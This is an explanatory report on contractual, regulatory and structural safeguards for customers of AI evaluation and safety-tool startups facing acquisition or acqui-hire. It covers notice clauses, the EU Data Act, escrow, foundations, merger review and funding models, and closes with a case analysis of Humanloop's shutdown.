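A change-of-control clause lets a customer end its contract, and perhaps recover prepaid fees, if somebody buys the supplier. This helps customers who want to leave, such as an AI lab whose rival has just bought its testing tool, but it doesn't keep the service running for those who want to stay. Such clauses typically apply when a buyer takes most of the shares or nearly all the assets, and an acqui-hire involves neither. A customer worried about an acqui-hire needs a clause that also applies if the founders or most of the engineers leave within a few months.

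A minimum-notice clause requires the supplier to keep the service running for a set time after it announces a closure. OpenAI gave users of its Evals service 180 days' notice, and Palo Alto Networks' policy provides for six months, so large companies can manage long notice periods. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to include a transition period in contracts for technology that supports critical functions. The supplier must keep providing the service during that period, so a startup that refuses the term can't sell to these customers for those functions.

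A startup may be unable to honour a notice clause once its engineers have gone. The customer can then claim damages, but software contracts often cap them at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, a customer that pays $60,000 a year and spends $200,000 on a hurried replacement recovers about $60,000 at most, and less if the startup has run out of money.

Data export is more dependable, because the customer can do most of it alone. The contract should list everything the customer may export, including logs, reviewers' judgments and the rules for scoring answers, and require a format other software can read. The customer can then copy new records to its own storage every night, so it would lose at most a day's records if the tool suddenly shut down. It would have to pay for the storage and protect a second copy of data that may be sensitive.

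### The EU Data Act

The European Union's Data Act gives customers of cloud services a right to move to another supplier. The contract can't require more than two months' notice. After the notice period, the old supplier has up to 30 days to help the customer move, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically impossible, and must keep the service running throughout. The customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data. From 12 January 2027, suppliers may not charge for any of this.

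These rules help customers leave a supplier that wants to keep them. They don't set a minimum notice period for a supplier that wants to close, which is the problem customers face after an acqui-hire. They may still give customers a stronger claim to their data during a shutdown if they ask to switch as soon as they hear about it.

Lawyers disagree about which tools the Act covers. DLA Piper (2025) advises that most providers of online software must comply, even under contracts signed before the rules took effect on 12 September 2025. In *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, Greenberg Traurig calls the definition of a covered service "genuinely contested" and thinks many software products could fall outside it. The firm also finds it unclear whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or can only demand its data.

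The EU may also exempt small and medium-sized software suppliers from most of the switching rules for contracts signed on or before 12 September 2025, under a compromise text that was still being negotiated in mid-2026. Most AI safety startups are small, so the exemption would cover many of the suppliers that larger companies are likely to buy. Newer contracts would keep the protection. According to Mondaq's *Data Act Deep Dive Part 3*, a European Commission expert group has published standard clauses for cloud contracts, which customers can use as a starting point.

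### Software escrow

In software escrow, a supplier deposits its source code with a third party, the escrow agent, which releases it to the customer under agreed conditions, usually if the supplier goes bankrupt, discontinues the product or fails to support it. All three parties have to sign the escrow agreement, normally at the same time as the main contract, and the customer usually pays the agent a yearly fee. After a release, the customer may use the code to keep its own copy of the software working but may not sell the code.

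Escrow was designed for software that customers ran on their own machines. An online evaluation platform also needs databases, servers and access keys, so a customer with only the code may need weeks to get the service working. Escrow agents therefore offer versions that include the hosting setup. A guardrail's deposit would also have to include its trained detection models. Even a complete deposit goes out of date, as LLM Guard's free code is doing, unless the customer can collect new attacks and retrain the models.

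No release of this kind is publicly known among the AI tools sold since 2024, but Qt, an older toolkit for building the windows and buttons of computer programs, has a similar arrangement. In 1998 its maker, Trolltech, set up a foundation with KDE, a free-software project that depended on Qt. If Qt's owner goes 12 months without releasing a free version, the foundation may publish Qt under a licence that lets anyone use it, even in commercial products. The arrangement carried over when Nokia bought Trolltech in 2008 and when Nokia sold Qt to Digia in 2012. Every new owner has a reason to keep releasing the free version, because stopping could let competitors use its paid product.

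### What founders can do before they sell

Founders can donate an open-source project to a foundation, which then holds the project's name and sets rules on who makes decisions. The startup's board has to agree, and investors may object, because a buyer will pay less for a project it can't fully control. After a sale, only the buyer can donate the project.

Isovalent gave Cilium, its software for connecting and securing cloud programs, to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation in 2021. Cisco, which also bought Robust Intelligence, agreed to buy Isovalent in December 2023. Cisco got the engineers and the paid version, but the foundation kept the Cilium name, and engineers from other companies already had a say in the project. If Promptfoo's founders had also given their tool to a foundation before March 2026, OpenAI could not have controlled the official version alone, and outside developers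 could have continued it under the name users already knew.

A foundation doesn't replace the engineers, however. In 2017, CoreOS gave the same foundation rkt, a program that runs software in isolated packages. Red Hat bought CoreOS the next year and backed a competing program. By 2019, rkt had so little activity that the foundation archived it, even though its code was still free.

AI companies have donated software and standards to foundations. Databricks gave MLflow, which includes tools for evaluating AI applications, to the Linux Foundation in 2020, but Databricks has not been sold since, so we don't know how the arrangement would hold up after a sale. In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP, its standard for connecting agents to outside tools, and OpenAI donated AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents, to a new fund under the Linux Foundation. OpenAI could still do the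 same with Promptfoo.

Becoming a public benefit corporation is a weaker safeguard. In Delaware, where many startups register, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. They can therefore turn down the highest bidder for one that promises to keep a tool open, but they don't have to, and customers can't sue if they choose the highest bidder. Only shareholders can sue, and they generally need at least 2% of the shares. A buyer that acquires the whole company can also vote to drop the status.

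Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, but it still closed the products of Vercept and Stainless. A board could sincerely believe that the engineers would do more good on other work, so a startup that wants to protect a tool would have to include keeping it available in its stated purpose.

Founders can also set conditions on the sale. When Google bought the AI lab DeepMind in 2014, the founders reportedly secured an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology. Google never published the board's membership. DeepMind then spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021. The founders had the most bargaining power before they signed, because afterwards they worked for Google.

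A condition lasts longer if someone outside the merged company can enforce it. The sale agreement could give customers that right, which English law allows, but such agreements usually deliberately exclude outsiders. It could also give the right to a foundation, as with Qt. A workable condition would be specific, because a general promise to support the community would be nearly impossible to enforce. For an evaluation tool, it could require 12 months of security updates and six months' notice of closure, with a fixed payment for breaking either promise.

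### Merger review

Governments can block a sale or attach conditions to it, and the threat of this once led a buyer to promise continued support for a free product. In 2009 the European Commission investigated Oracle's purchase of Sun, which owned MySQL, a free database that competed with Oracle's own. Oracle publicly promised to keep releasing new versions of MySQL under an open-source licence for five years, and to spend more on its development in each of the next three years than Sun had in its last year. The Commission then approved the purchase. Oracle made these promises because MySQL was important to competition in a large market. A regulator would have less reason to ask for similar promises about an AI tool with a dozen rivals.

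In the United States, companies must notify the government of most purchases worth more than $133.9 million before completing them. Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026) explains that acqui-hires can avoid this requirement because the law covers purchases of shares or assets. Hiring a startup's staff is neither, and lawyers generally don't count a non-exclusive licence to its technology as an asset purchase, because the startup remains free to license it to others.

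Under Rule 801.90, the authorities can disregard a structure that companies chose in order to avoid notification, and judge the deal by its substance. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) discusses the rule in connection with Nvidia, which licensed technology from the AI chip startup Groq and hired its key employees. Two US senators suggested in March that Nvidia had broken the rule. The Justice Department is now investigating the $17 billion deal, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). The department could fine Nvidia but is unlikely to undo the deal. Nvidia called the arrangement an example of the American system promoting innovation.

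#### The UK decision on Microsoft and Inflection

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has gone further in treating a hired team as a business. In September 2024 it decided that it could review Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger, because the deal had moved almost all of the startup's staff to Microsoft. It then cleared the deal.

Under British law, a merger happens when two "enterprises" stop being distinct. An enterprise is a set of business activities, which needn't be a legal entity. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* reasons that developers are at the core of an AI business because the technology quickly becomes obsolete without further development, and concludes that acquiring a team with the relevant knowledge may count as a merger "even without further assets". Microsoft had obtained Inflection's intellectual property as well as its team, which let the team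 continue its earlier plans, so the CMA did not have to decide a case in which a company acquired only a team.

The deal also had to be big enough for the CMA to review. The CMA counted visits to chatbot websites and attributed ChatGPT's visits to Microsoft because of its influence over OpenAI. Microsoft and Inflection together had more than 25% of visits, with Inflection contributing no more than five percentage points.

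Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter. Its chatbot, Pi, had few users and had struggled to keep them. Pi stood out for its emotional intelligence, which rivals could copy if customers came to want it. None of the potential business customers who had looked at Inflection's models found them more attractive than established alternatives.

The CMA could use its reasoning about teams to review a future acqui-hire, but its reasons for clearance would also apply to most makers of AI safety tools. A regulator that finds plenty of good substitutes has no grounds to intervene, even if customers will spend several expensive months switching to one.

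#### What the FTC has said since

The FTC has become more critical of acqui-hires but hasn't yet changed the rules. In January 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said it was starting to look closely at them and might issue guidance, though no single rule could fit every case. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) distinguishes the concern that companies may be using acqui-hires to avoid reporting deals from the concern that they may be removing young competitors. Commissioner Mark Meador also warned of talent hoarding. The FTC can challenge such deals even if nobody had to report them.

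In March the FTC and the Justice Department asked the public whether notification rules should cover acqui-hires and non-exclusive licences. The FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) describes a rise in unreported deals that leave a startup "intact but not competitively viable". The next day the FTC's top antitrust official said some of these deals appeared designed solely to avoid reporting, according to *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (Koenig, 2026).

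In June, Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the FTC had got better at finding acqui-hires before they closed, which matters because completed deals are hard to undo, particularly once employees have started new jobs. He was studying whether the agency had enough power. But he also called the market for language models very competitive and thought companies in it were more likely to buy technology to improve their products than to eliminate a rival.

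Ferguson was alarmed about deals worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. He recalled that acqui-hires used to involve only a handful of engineers. Humanloop's was still one of these small deals, and a threshold low enough to cover it would also cover thousands of harmless ones.

### Staying independent

A startup that doesn't sell has to find money elsewhere. HiddenLayer raised $100 million in September 2026. Arghire reported that it would use some of the money to secure AI coding agents while they run. HiddenLayer can now pay engineers and compete with Palo Alto Networks and Check Point for several more years, and its customers avoid a change of owner in the meantime.

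The drawback of venture capital is that investors expect a large return. Suppose the new investors received 20% of HiddenLayer for their $100 million, which would value the whole company at $500 million. To triple their money, they would need to sell their shares when the company was valued at $1.5 billion, more than twice what Palo Alto Networks reportedly paid for Protect AI. HiddenLayer could reach that value by listing on a stock exchange or by selling to a very large buyer, such as an AI lab or one of the biggest security companies. Venture capital funds usually aim to return their investors' money within about ten years, so raising money from them often postpones a sale without ruling one out.

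A startup that hasn't been sold can still have conflicts of interest. Microsoft, which trains AI models, co-led HiddenLayer's $50 million funding round in 2023 through its investment fund, M12. A minority investor can't dictate what HiddenLayer's tests find, but customers using those tests to compare Microsoft's models with others should know about the investment.

A startup can also fund its growth entirely from customer revenue. It then owes investors nothing, but it has to compete with products that security companies can add cheaply to existing contracts. This approach is most realistic for a tool that needs only a small team. A guardrail would be harder to fund this way because it needs constant research into new attacks.

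Nonprofits such as METR and Transluce have no shareholders who could sell them. A US charity must keep using its assets for charitable purposes, so its founders can't keep the proceeds of a sale. But nonprofits still need income, and the Tech Policy Press article that proposed a common assessment fund argued that donations are too unpredictable to support the field. It suggested that each leading AI company pay in 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which it put at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. The fund would choose the evaluators and rotate those working with a single lab. That could give nonprofits a steadier income, but the labs would have to agree to pay for evaluators they had not chosen.

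Nonprofit status also doesn't stop staff from leaving. A lab can hire a nonprofit's researchers as easily as Anthropic hired Humanloop's, and it can usually pay them far more than the nonprofit does. Nonprofit status can also come to matter less over time. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015, but its main business is now a public benefit corporation in which the original nonprofit holds a minority stake.

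### What would have helped a Humanloop customer?

Humanloop's customers had 53 days, until 8 September 2025, to leave a platform whose code they could not see. The table gives estimates of what each safeguard would have changed if customers or the founders had arranged it in time.

| Safeguard | Likely effect | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Standard change-of-control clause | None, because Anthropic didn't buy the company | None |
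| 180-day notice clause | Service until 13 January 2026, if enough engineers stayed | 127 extra days |
| Nightly data export | Kept the logs and individual judgments | All but the last day's records |
| EU Data Act, had it applied | More time to retrieve data, for customers in the EU | 7 to 69 extra days |
| Escrow, including the hosting setup | A private copy for customers able to run it | No fixed end, but no updates |
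| Open-source code held by a foundation | A public version that other companies could host | No fixed end, if somebody maintained it |
| Public benefit status | Probably none | None |
| Condition in the deal with Anthropic | A longer closing period | Whatever the founders negotiated |
| Merger review | Probably none | None |

The Data Act took effect four days after Humanloop closed. The range in the table is for a customer who asked to switch on 17 July, the day of the closure email, if the closure could not cut the process short. The 30-day transition and the 30 days for retrieving data would have ended on 15 September with no notice period, or on 16 November with two months' notice first.

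Public benefit status would probably have changed nothing, because Humanloop's founders believed that joining Anthropic served their mission. A merger review would have been unlikely, because Humanloop was too small to meet the usual financial thresholds and Anthropic had no competing evaluation product. Even if regulators had investigated fully, they would have found many competitors ready to take Humanloop's customers.

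Nightly export would have solved most of the problem for a small team with 50 test cases, and would have taken perhaps a day to set up. Gusto would have needed more, since its engineers relied on Humanloop to stop bad releases. The extra 127 days would have let Gusto run the old and new systems side by side and check that they gave similar scores. Escrow might have suited Filevine, which already ran Humanloop in its own section of Amazon's cloud. Anthropic had not bought the code, so it had no ownership rights to prevent the code's release from escrow.

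A condition in the deal would have covered every customer, including those too small to negotiate. If three engineers cost $300,000 a year each, keeping them on the old platform for another 127 days would have cost about $313,000, plus server costs. Anthropic or the engineers might have refused. But only the founders could have asked on customers' behalf, and they had to ask before accepting their new jobs.
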